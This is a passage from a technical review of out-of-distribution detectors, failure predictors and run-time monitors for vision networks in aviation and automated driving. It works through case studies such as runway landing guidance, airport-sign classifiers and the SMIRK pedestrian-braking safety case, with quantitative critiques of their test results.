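| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
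|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + training distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Training distribution + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

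Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because combining them nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. This is generous, since the separate gains add up to 12.7% and the combination achieved 9.7%.

The results in the last column are even less encouraging. The three monitors together halved the residual hazard, but only by rejecting 40.8% of all images. Their safety gain was 9.7%, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have given 8.2%. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Only the monitor of model scope did much better than chance, since the model got 38% of the images it rejected wrong. Adding the monitor of the training distribution to the other two led to many more rejections without making the model more reliable on the accepted images.

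The loss of availability depends partly on how it is defined. An aircraft outside the ODD should not be using the network, so rejecting its images is correct even if the network can find the runway in them. The error-based measures still count rejecting those images as lost availability.

### The same monitors on damaged images

The main test contained only clean synthetic images, which gave the monitor of the training distribution little to find. Dario and colleagues therefore added five kinds of damage to the test images at three strengths each. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so they left out the ODD monitor. The table shows six of the 15 results, again as shares of all images:

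| Damage | Network errors | Training distribution: gain | Training distribution: cost | Model scope: gain | Model scope: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Noise, light | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
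| Noise, heavy | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The monitor of the training distribution left no residual hazard in six tests, meaning that it caught every error, but it rejected at least 99.8% of the images in each. For medium defocus blur, its gain and cost add up to 100%, which means that it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues accept this on the grounds that such damage is rare in practice. Rejecting nearly every image is reasonable for heavy noise, where the network gets four images in five wrong. For light noise, it throws away many more correct predictions, because the network still gets two-thirds of the images right.

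Frosted blur shows the opposite problem. At medium strength, the network's error rate was nearly twice as high as on clean images, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same as before. This blur apparently changes the four simple properties the monitor measures very little.

The model-scope monitor caught few errors on damaged images. Under heavy noise, it rejected 46% of the images the network got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the logits of objects the network has detected, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing.

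These results support using input checks and model checks together, because the two fail under different conditions. But Dario and colleagues say that availability with their monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Guérin and colleagues say that OOD detection is the wrong goal. Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods don't achieve even that goal. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a feature score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training images, and a logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose.

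For features, the main evidence is the overlap between dogs and cats in a network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. For logits, Li and colleagues describe two failures:

1. **ID images can be ambiguous.** Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network may hesitate between them. These images are still ID. When the researchers compared them with images of unseen classes, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.
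2. **OOD images can look clear-cut.** Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of the logit scores was over 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit scores they tested did about as well as chance.

They argue that the popular remedies don't solve this problem. One remedy is to train several networks, or to estimate a range of plausible weights for one network, and treat disagreement as a sign of OOD data. This disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it would disappear with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. In a test with three classes, detection did get worse as they added training data.

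Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It identified bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Outlier Exposure can increase the number of errors a network makes. In one test on CIFAR-10, it reduced the network's accuracy on images with changed appearance by more than 10%, because training had rewarded uncertainty on a wide range of pictures. OOD detection improved on most of the tests with unseen classes, so an engineer who measured only detection would have missed the drop in accuracy.

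### How far the argument goes

A defender of logit scores can reply that safety engineers often want to measure uncertainty between known classes. A network that gives two labels similar scores is more likely to choose the wrong one, so flagging an ambiguous ID image may catch an error. Some of the false alarms that Li and colleagues describe are therefore useful warnings by the error-based standard.

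This reply addresses only part of their evidence. If a photograph shows both a desk and a keyboard, the network may be uncertain between two correct labels, and flagging the photograph catches no error. More importantly, the reply does not account for confident predictions on unseen classes. Every such prediction is wrong, so a detector that accepts one has failed by either standard.

A better reply is that no method can detect every kind of OOD input from ID data alone without further assumptions, as Fang and colleagues proved. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but such an estimate also needs assumptions about the OOD inputs. If every detector must rely on a substitute measure, the practical question is how well that measure works on the inputs a particular system will encounter.

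How closely flagged inputs match the model's errors varies a great deal. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that many scores perform worse when developers change how they train the classifier, and that scores that use richer internal features are less affected. It also found that a more accurate classifier does not reliably give better OOD detection.

Some apparent detection failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "OOD" images included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, who used clean benchmarks. It also found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to OOD data.

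Li and colleagues are therefore right that a good result on one kind of OOD image does not guarantee a good result on another. Their claim that the whole approach is misconceived goes further than their evidence, since they acknowledge that these scores sometimes work reasonably well and that training on more varied data generally improves them.

### Learning to predict failure from damaged images

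If errors are the real target, developers can train a monitor on examples of them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a method from the University of York and the University of Oxford. It has seven steps:

1. List the conditions that could affect the network, and write image transformations that imitate them.
2. Apply every combination of these transformations, at several strengths, to a set of clean images. Each combination produces one degraded dataset.
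3. Measure the network's accuracy on each degraded dataset.
4. Give each dataset a safety level based on that accuracy.
5. Pool the images and divide them into training and test sets.
6. Train a second network to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test the second network.

Their example network reads German speed limit signs with 98% accuracy. They transformed 4,110 clean images with haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a fixed colour C, so that x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where ε is the strength. They used every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths, which gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. The network's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 datasets, which they labelled safe for normal driving. It was between 40% and 70% on seven, where the vehicle would have to slow down, and below 40% on three, where automated driving would have to end.

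The finished monitor predicted the right level for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for always predicting "normal". But the developers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so copies of the same photograph almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets, with the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would handle new signs, and almost no evidence of how it would handle snow, graffiti or a sign the network has never seen. Dario and colleagues avoided this overlap by keeping all images of a runway in the same set.

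The labels also describe conditions instead of individual images. If the network classifies 75% of the signs in a dataset correctly, every image in that dataset gets the label "normal", including the quarter the network misclassifies. The monitor can learn that thick haze is dangerous, but not that the network confuses one particular sign with another in clear weather.

### Predicting missed people

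A monitor for object detectors can instead learn from one label per image. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained such a monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* to predict when YOLOv8, a newer YOLO network, has missed a person. They label an image unsafe if the network missed at least one person, and they ignore all other objects.

The monitor, KGFP, combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, the general-purpose encoder that was the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3. One part turns the YOLOv8 features into a list of 64 numbers, using DINO's features as well, and another turns the DINO features into a second list of 64. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the score for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones, without changing YOLOv8 or DINO.

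The researchers chose this design so that an unfamiliar image would produce a warning by default, because two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles. But training does not guarantee that an unfamiliar image will produce unrelated vectors, so only tests can show whether it does.

KGFP was trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of safe images. For the images each monitor accepted, the table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found. The monitors based on nearest neighbours and on DINO are included for comparison.

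| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbour | DINO features only, trained on failures | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Average of six new styles and conditions | 29.1% | 32.8% | 30.0% | 34.2% |

An image in which the network misses a person usually looks no more unusual than other images. The three OOD scores in the study were barely better than chance at separating safe from unsafe photographs, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, compared with 0.929 for KGFP. On ordinary photographs, KGFP reduced the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%.

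Much of the gain seems to come from training on failures rather than from the angle between the lists. When the researchers replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier that used the same features and labels, the result on COCO fell by less than one percentage point, to 83.7%. They acknowledge that the comparison with OOD scores is uneven because those scores were trained only on safe images.

The all-or-nothing label may also make the task easier than it looks. If a network has a 95% chance of finding each person, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 90% of pictures with two people but in only 36% of pictures with 20. A monitor could therefore score well by learning to reject pictures of crowds, which would seriously limit its use on a busy street.

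### What failure predictors lose

KGFP's advantage almost disappears on new kinds of image. Averaged over the six new styles and conditions, it beat the nearest-neighbour score by only 1.4 percentage points, and it did worse on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results show 34.2% for the new ones. YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people even in the new kinds of image that KGFP accepted.

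Like trained discriminators, failure predictors depend on their training examples. The York monitor learns little about snow from examples of haze and blur, and KGFP learns little about missed people in drawings from examples of missed people in photographs.

Failures are also harder to collect as networks improve. A network with 99.9% accuracy makes only about 1,000 errors on a million labelled images, and those may not include the errors that matter most in service. Developers can collect more failures by damaging images, as in the York method, but the monitor then depends on how realistic the damage is. KGFP took its failures and its threshold from photographs that YOLOv8 had been trained on. The network may fail differently on new photographs, and the false alarm rate there may not be 5%.

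Each failure predictor is also specific to one version of one network. Retraining the network may change which errors it makes, so the monitor then needs new labels and a new test. KGFP must run DINO alongside YOLOv8, which adds significant computation. Its developers did not test it against deliberate attacks.

A failure predictor and an OOD detector can cover different cells of the two-by-two table when a system faces both ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs. The failure predictor is more useful on inputs like its training examples, where OOD scores predict errors poorly. The OOD detector can flag inputs unlike those examples, where the failure predictor is no longer reliable. As the runway study showed, however, each added monitor also increases the number of correct outputs rejected, so engineers need to test the monitors together on the same images rather than add up their separate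 results.

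## What the system does with a flagged input

Engineers who add a monitor also have to design what happens after it flags an input. Usually, the vision network does the task, a checker decides whether the system may use each output, and a fallback takes over when the checker rejects one. Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

The checker and the fallback can be much simpler than the network, so engineers can test them more thoroughly. A distribution discriminator is an imperfect checker because it usually shares the network's camera, processor and weights, so a single fault can disable both. If the processor stops, the discriminator can't raise a flag, so the system should treat a missing or late result as one.

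### When a response is safe

| Response | Safe if | Can fail because |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame and extrapolate from earlier ones | The scene changes slowly and the problem lasts only a few frames | The vehicle turns sharply, or the fault persists |
| Use another sensor | That sensor can do the task alone and is not affected by the same problem | Fog that hides the road from a camera may also weaken a laser scanner |
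| Slow down or stop | The vehicle can stop within clear space, and stopping there is not itself dangerous | An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car may stop in front of a lorry |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available, understands the situation and has time to act | The person is distracted or gets the warning too late |

If a network error and a fallback failure do equal harm, acting on the flag reduces the risk only when the fallback fails less often than the network would be wrong on the flagged inputs. A fallback that starts too late counts as a failure. In the runway study described in the previous section, the network was wrong on about 21% of the clean images that the monitor of the training distribution rejected. For those images, a fallback that failed 5% of the time would have removed about three-quarters of the harm, and one that failed 30% of the time would have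 increased it.

Time is often the tighter limit. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If an unfamiliar object comes into view 60 metres ahead, the car has 20 metres, or one second, to flag it, decide how to respond and start braking. If a driver needed five seconds to take over, the car would travel 100 metres before the driver could brake.

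Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to an alert before deployment. The plan should define what to do immediately, how to assess the alert's effect, and how to correct its cause.

### From flagged frames to one decision

A car can't brake for every flagged frame. At 10 frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false decisions by requiring several flags close together before the system acts.

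Suppose the system divides the video into half-second windows of five frames and acts when the detector flags at least four of them. If the frames are independent, the probability of a false decision in one window is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00003

With 7,200 windows an hour, that is about one false decision every five hours. If the detector flags 90% of OOD frames, the rule catches 92% of windows containing only OOD frames.

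The rule also adds a delay. If an OOD object first appears in the third frame of a window, only three frames remain, so the system must wait for the next window. It may decide up to 0.8 seconds after the object appears, by which time the car has used 16 of its 20 spare metres.

The calculation greatly underestimates the rate of false decisions if the flags cluster. Suppose one window in 20 shows an ordinary but difficult scene, such as low sun, in which the detector flags each frame with probability 0.81. In all other windows, the probability is 0.01. The average flag rate is still 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5%, but a difficult window triggers a false decision 76% of the time.

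| Pattern of false flags | False flags per hour | False decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 1,800 | 0.2 |
| Clustered in difficult windows | 1,800 | 273 |
| All five frames in a window always agree | 1,800 | 360 |

Misses cluster too, because a detector that accepts an unfamiliar object in one frame will probably accept it in the next. The 92% figure is therefore also optimistic.

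Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, measured how long a network's errors persist in real video as an aircraft approaches a runway. For five of the quantities the network estimates, the correlation times were between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. At their camera's six frames a second, averaging 16 to 21 consecutive frames therefore gives only about as much information as one independent frame. Flags may not last exactly as long as errors, but if they did, collecting the equivalent of five independent frames would take about 15 seconds. A second sensor that fails for different reasons may provide better evidence than a longer window of frames.

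### Slow drift

Some changes are too small to see in one image but become clear over hundreds. Hodge and colleagues note that trends within sets of samples can also show that a system has left its intended domain. A batch test compares a set of recent images with a fixed reference set, such as the training images.

The simplest batch test compares average scores. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a film of dirt on the lens lowers every score by 0.2. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean images now flags 7.4%, so most dirty images still pass. But the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.03, so the batch test would detect a drop of 0.2, which is more than six standard errors, almost every time.

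The images have to be nearly independent for this to work. If the scores stayed about the same for three seconds at a time, at six frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames would give only as much information as about 56 independent ones. The standard error would then be 0.13, and the same fall could easily be due to chance. Images taken minutes apart, or on different trips, make a much better batch.

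Another version trains a classifier to tell recent images from reference images, then tests it on images it wasn't trained on. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 100 test images from each set, it would get 117 or more of the 200 right by chance only about 1% of the time. This method can find differences that a test on the discriminator's scores would miss, such as a small smudge in the same corner of every recent image.

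Batch tests can also detect problems that can't be seen in any single image. For example, a frozen camera may send the same familiar picture repeatedly. Every copy scores well, but the batch has no variety. Or a hospital may begin to X-ray many more children than before. Each image may be in-distribution, but the network's average accuracy could fall if it performs worse on children.

A classifier reacts to any difference, including a new season or a new image format, so engineers have to find out what it detected and check some of the network's outputs before they decide whether the change matters. The reference set must also stay fixed, because a test that compares each week with the last may never detect slow drift. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate raises about one every four days. Batch tests are too slow to trigger emergency braking,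 but their results can prompt a maintenance team to clean a lens or recalibrate a camera.

### Guiding an aircraft to a runway

The network that Balduzzi and colleagues studied belongs to a landing guidance system for light aircraft. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed the system and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system should work in daylight on hard runways, from 2 nautical miles out to 0.3. It processes camera images in four steps:

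1. A detection network finds runways in the full image, and conventional software tracks them from frame to frame.
2. Four networks with the same design receive a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the selected runway. Each estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture, along with the uncertainty of those estimates.
3. Conventional software uses these numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude.
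4. A filter smooths the results using a model of how the aircraft moves.

The design includes two kinds of OOD check. The first compares a rough position from other instruments with the specified limits, and compares image properties such as brightness and sharpness with their normal ranges. The second uses the uncertainty of the four networks. For a single estimated quantity, the calculation is

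total variance = average of the four predicted variances + variance of the four estimates

Suppose the networks estimate an angle as 9.8, 10, 10 and 10.2 degrees, each with a predicted variance of 0.04. The variance of the estimates is 0.02, so the total variance is 0.06. If the crop shows a river and the estimates are 4, 9, 11 and 16 degrees, the total rises to 18.54. The detector divides the variances and covariances of the six quantities by typical values from training, then combines them into one score. A high score here means the input is unfamiliar, which reverses the convention used so far. This method suits a network that estimates quantities and has no softmax layer.

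In the test, the in-distribution (ID) data were crops with runways, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) data were crops in which the detection network had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, recall was 0.964 and precision was 0.986. Recall rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, so "positive" must mean accepted as ID. The discriminator therefore falsely flagged 3.6% of the runway crops as OOD, and 1.4% of the crops it accepted contained no runway.

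The miss rate depends on how many OOD crops the test contained. It would be 1.4% if the test had as many OOD crops as ID crops, but 14% if it had a tenth as many. Balduzzi and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise the product of precision and recall on these data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The ID crops that the detector wrongly flagged showed runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close.

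The team demonstrated the landing system in Florida on 31 March 2021, with two flights and eighteen approaches in a Cessna 182. They had disabled OOD detection because it was not fully implemented, so the flights provide no direct evidence that it works. The guidance was often good. On the first approach, it began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS measurements most of the time. It also worked on several approaches to runways missing from the training data.

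The failures show what a checker could and couldn't have caught:

- **A river with two bridges.** The system briefly tracked it as a runway. This is exactly the kind of false detection that the OOD detector was later tested on.
- **Two parallel runways.** On two approaches, the system failed to settle on the correct one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. This was a safe response, because a pilot was flying the aircraft.
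- **Evening light.** FAA pilots reported that the system did not detect a runway they could see. The last landing took place well outside the specified light conditions, where giving no guidance was acceptable.
- **A wrong runway width.** An error in the database made the system slightly underestimate distance and height. A width that is 5% too small makes both about 5% too small. The image is perfectly normal, so no OOD detector could notice the error.

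Balduzzi and colleagues also rated possible failures on aviation's scale of severity:

| Failure | Pilot assistance | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| False alarms from monitoring | Minor | Minor |

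Detection reduces the severity of wrong guidance in an autonomous landing from catastrophic to minor, but only because the analysis assumes that the aircraft has another way to land. That assumption may not hold if GPS fails, and one purpose of the project was to find out whether the system could serve as a backup in that situation. A GPS failure may also remove the position that the first OOD check needs.

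The ratings also determine how carefully engineers must build the checker. Aviation uses design assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. For autonomous landing, Balduzzi and colleagues assign level A to both the monitoring function and the guidance. Level A is a demanding standard for an OOD score computed from the guidance networks.

### Reading airport signs

A second aviation project uses another neural network as the checker. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network that finds airport signs while an aircraft is taxiing. In its simplest use, the system reads signs aloud to the pilot, which requires only level D. A level C version would warn the pilot about a sign such as "do not enter", then brake if the pilot did not react, though the pilot could override it. A version that helped to steer an autonomous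 aircraft would need level B or A.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues) upgrades the design from level D to level C by adding a second network. Aviation guidelines allow two sufficiently different level D components to form a level C system because such components are less likely to make the same mistake.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage | Faster R-CNN, two stages |
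| Layers in the main feature extractor | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Simulator that supplied the images | FlightGear | X-Plane |

A safety monitor compares the outputs of the two networks, which different people developed. It passes on the first network's result only if both networks detect the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum overlap at 32% of the total area the two boxes cover, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

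This threshold is lenient enough that two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by just over half their width and still pass. It was also chosen for availability, which is a poor indicator of how many wrong outputs the monitor blocks. Even at 95% availability, the monitor could block one frame in 20, or one every two seconds at ten frames a second. The original design processes each image separately, so it would need another rule to combine results over time.

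Two different networks can still fail together. If each is wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. But if a dirty lens or an unusual sign makes both networks wrong on 2% of images, the joint error rate is at least 2%. The monitor catches these shared errors only when the networks are wrong in different ways. If both miss a sign completely, the monitor may have nothing to compare.

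Blocking an output is not always safe. If the monitor blocks a correct detection of a "do not enter" sign, the system neither warns the pilot nor brakes the aircraft. The pilot needs to know when the system is unavailable, because they could otherwise take its silence to mean that there is no sign.

The research paper has no OOD detector and lists OOD detection as future work. MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* adds a detector. The example trains several YOLO networks, creates and tests a discriminator, and then generates code for the discriminator so that it can monitor the network in operation. The example mentions YOLO v3 as a possible first network, while the paper used YOLOv2.

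The discriminator and the safety monitor could complement each other. If two networks agree on a wrong answer for an unfamiliar sign, the discriminator could still flag it. The monitor could catch cases where the networks disagree about a familiar sign that the discriminator would accept. The vendor's example shows how to build this arrangement but is not evidence that it makes taxiing safer. Engineers would also have to test the generated code, because small numerical differences can change a label.

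### Computing cost and delay

A checker that works well on a desktop computer may be too slow for a vehicle. In the Florida flights, the camera could supply six frames a second, but the onboard computer could run the runway detection network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between detections, the system estimated where the runway had moved in the image. During sharp turns, it lost the runway and needed a few seconds to find it again. If the system required three successive detections, they would span at least 2.8 seconds at the onboard computer's rate, compared with a third of a second at the camera's full rate.

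Calculating an uncertainty score takes almost no computation once its networks have run, but running four networks instead of one takes roughly four times as much computation. Each of the four networks in the landing system is small, with about 2.25 million adjustable weights. The sign classifier's checker depends on a second, more elaborate network, and the safety monitor can't compare the results until the slower network has finished.

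The sign classifier's requirements allow 100 milliseconds for the network to process an image and 500 milliseconds for the whole detection. Dmitriev and colleagues say they chose these figures arbitrarily. At a taxiing speed of 10 metres per second, an aircraft travels 5 metres in 500 milliseconds, and the system should recognise a sign up to 75 metres away.

Suppose the network itself takes 80 of the 100 milliseconds. At the relative running times measured in the BROAD study, adding its five-score combination would bring the total to between 95 and 100 milliseconds, and the eight-score version could take more than a second. These ratios may differ on an embedded processor, so engineers have to measure them on the actual device. For this reason, MathWorks compares the speed of the original network with that of its generated code.

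Available memory can also limit which scores are practical. With 50,000 training images, 512 features per image and four bytes per number, a nearest-neighbour score has to store about 102 megabytes. The covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis score on the same features takes about 1 megabyte.

Engineers must also decide whether the system waits for the checker before acting on an output. Waiting delays every output, but if the system doesn't wait, the vehicle may already be acting on an output when the checker flags it. Acting first is reasonable only for actions the system can reverse before they cause harm, such as a slight change of course.

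## How the detector is used in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of claims, evidence and assumptions. For example, one claim might be that a car brakes for pedestrians in clear daylight, and the evidence might be test results. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, for example that the test images resemble those from the car's camera. Engineers break large claims into smaller ones until each either has evidence or is declared as an assumption, so that an outside assessor can check every step.

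Hodge and colleagues point out that the safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system operates. A distribution discriminator's test results are evidence before deployment, and its flags in service can show that an assumption no longer holds. If the case assumes that OOD inputs are very rare and the detector starts to flag far more inputs than its false alarm rate explains, the engineers have to reopen the case.

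### An argument in four steps

A typical argument that relies on a discriminator has four steps:

1. On ID inputs, the network's error rate is no higher than a stated limit.
2. The detector flags at least a stated share of OOD inputs.
3. After a flag, the system responds safely and in time.
4. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

| Step | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
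| 1. Performance on ID inputs | Independent tests on new images from the whole ODD | The test images leave out part of the ODD, or developers change the network afterwards |
| 2. Detection | Tests on each kind of OOD input expected in service | Service brings a kind that nobody sampled |
| 3. Response | Timed tests of the complete system | The flag comes too late, or the fallback has the same fault as the network |
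| 4. Remaining risk | Estimates of how often OOD inputs occur and how much harm each failure does | The estimates are wrong, or nobody counted the harm from false alarms |

The last step can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. Its detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and the fallback fails on 2% of flagged inputs. The table gives the expected failures in a million inputs for two frequencies of OOD inputs:

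| Source of failure | 1 input in 100 is OOD | 1 input in 10,000 is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong on accepted ID inputs | 980 | 990 |
| Fallback fails after a false alarm | 198 | 200 |
| Network wrong on accepted OOD inputs | 500 | 5 |
| Fallback fails after a correct flag | 180 | 2 |
| Total with the detector | 1,858 | 1,197 |
| Total without the detector | 5,990 | 1,050 |

The same detector removes more than two-thirds of the failures in one case and increases them by 14% in the other. A good detection rate therefore can't support the conclusion without an estimate of how often OOD inputs occur.

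### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the vision component of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

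A workshop identified two possible hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The OOD detector is therefore there to prevent ghost braking, and a flag has an unusual effect:

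1. The radar finds an object on a collision course.
2. A YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the OOD detector checks the part of the image inside the network's box.
4. A set of simple rules checks whether the result is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes.

When the detector flags an object as out-of-distribution, SMIRK cancels the braking and leaves the driver in charge. This is correct for a traffic cone, but if the detector flags a pedestrian, the pedestrian loses the protection SMIRK is meant to provide.

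### The autoencoder

SMIRK's detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. The list here has 1,024 numbers. An autoencoder that has learned from pedestrians should rebuild pedestrians well and other objects badly. The detector measures the difference between the N original pixel values x_i and the rebuilt values x′_i:

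error = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The detector flags the image if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel. A high error means the image is unfamiliar. Scores are usually higher for familiar images, so the score here is the negative of the error.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out a single strange object. If an object fills 1% of the image and the autoencoder reconstructs it ten times worse than the background, the average error rises by only 9%. They then switched to the contents of the network's bounding box, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. This made objects easier to judge, but the autoencoder no longer checked the rest of the scene.

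Two further design decisions affect the safety argument. The detector ignores objects less than 10 metres away because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that distance. Once it flags an object, the object also stays flagged. This rule prevents an unflagged frame a tenth of a second later from triggering the brakes, but it also means that one false alarm on a pedestrian permanently cancels the braking.

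### How AMLAS structures the case

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages, each ending with its own argument, and requires 34 pieces of documentation.

| Stage | Question | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system hazards can the component cause? | Identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
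| 2. Requirements | What must the component achieve, in numbers? | Set limits on misses, false detections, position errors and speed |
| 3. Data | Are the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate? | Generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes |
| 4. Learning | Did training produce a suitable model? | Trained the network and tested it on internal data |
| 5. Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on new data? | Gave separate data to engineers who had not developed the model |
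| 6. Deployment | Does it work in the complete system? | Ran simulated drives |

The team drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to the context, assumptions and evidence they depend on. The top claim is that the vision component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Beside it, the team stated the assumption, based on the hazard workshop, that these requirements are the right ones. If the workshop overlooked a hazard, the car could be dangerous even if every claim below were true.

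The simulator offers eight pedestrians and five shapes, and the team used different ones for development, internal testing and verification. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, along with cylinders. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

### What the tests found

The table gives results on the verification data, with the limits that the team applied in its test report:

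| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. The network alone makes too many false detections to meet them. The detector solved this problem by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but within 80 metres it added 2,762 misses while removing 307 false detections, or nine misses for every false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres. The internal test did not reveal this problem, because there the detector removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses.

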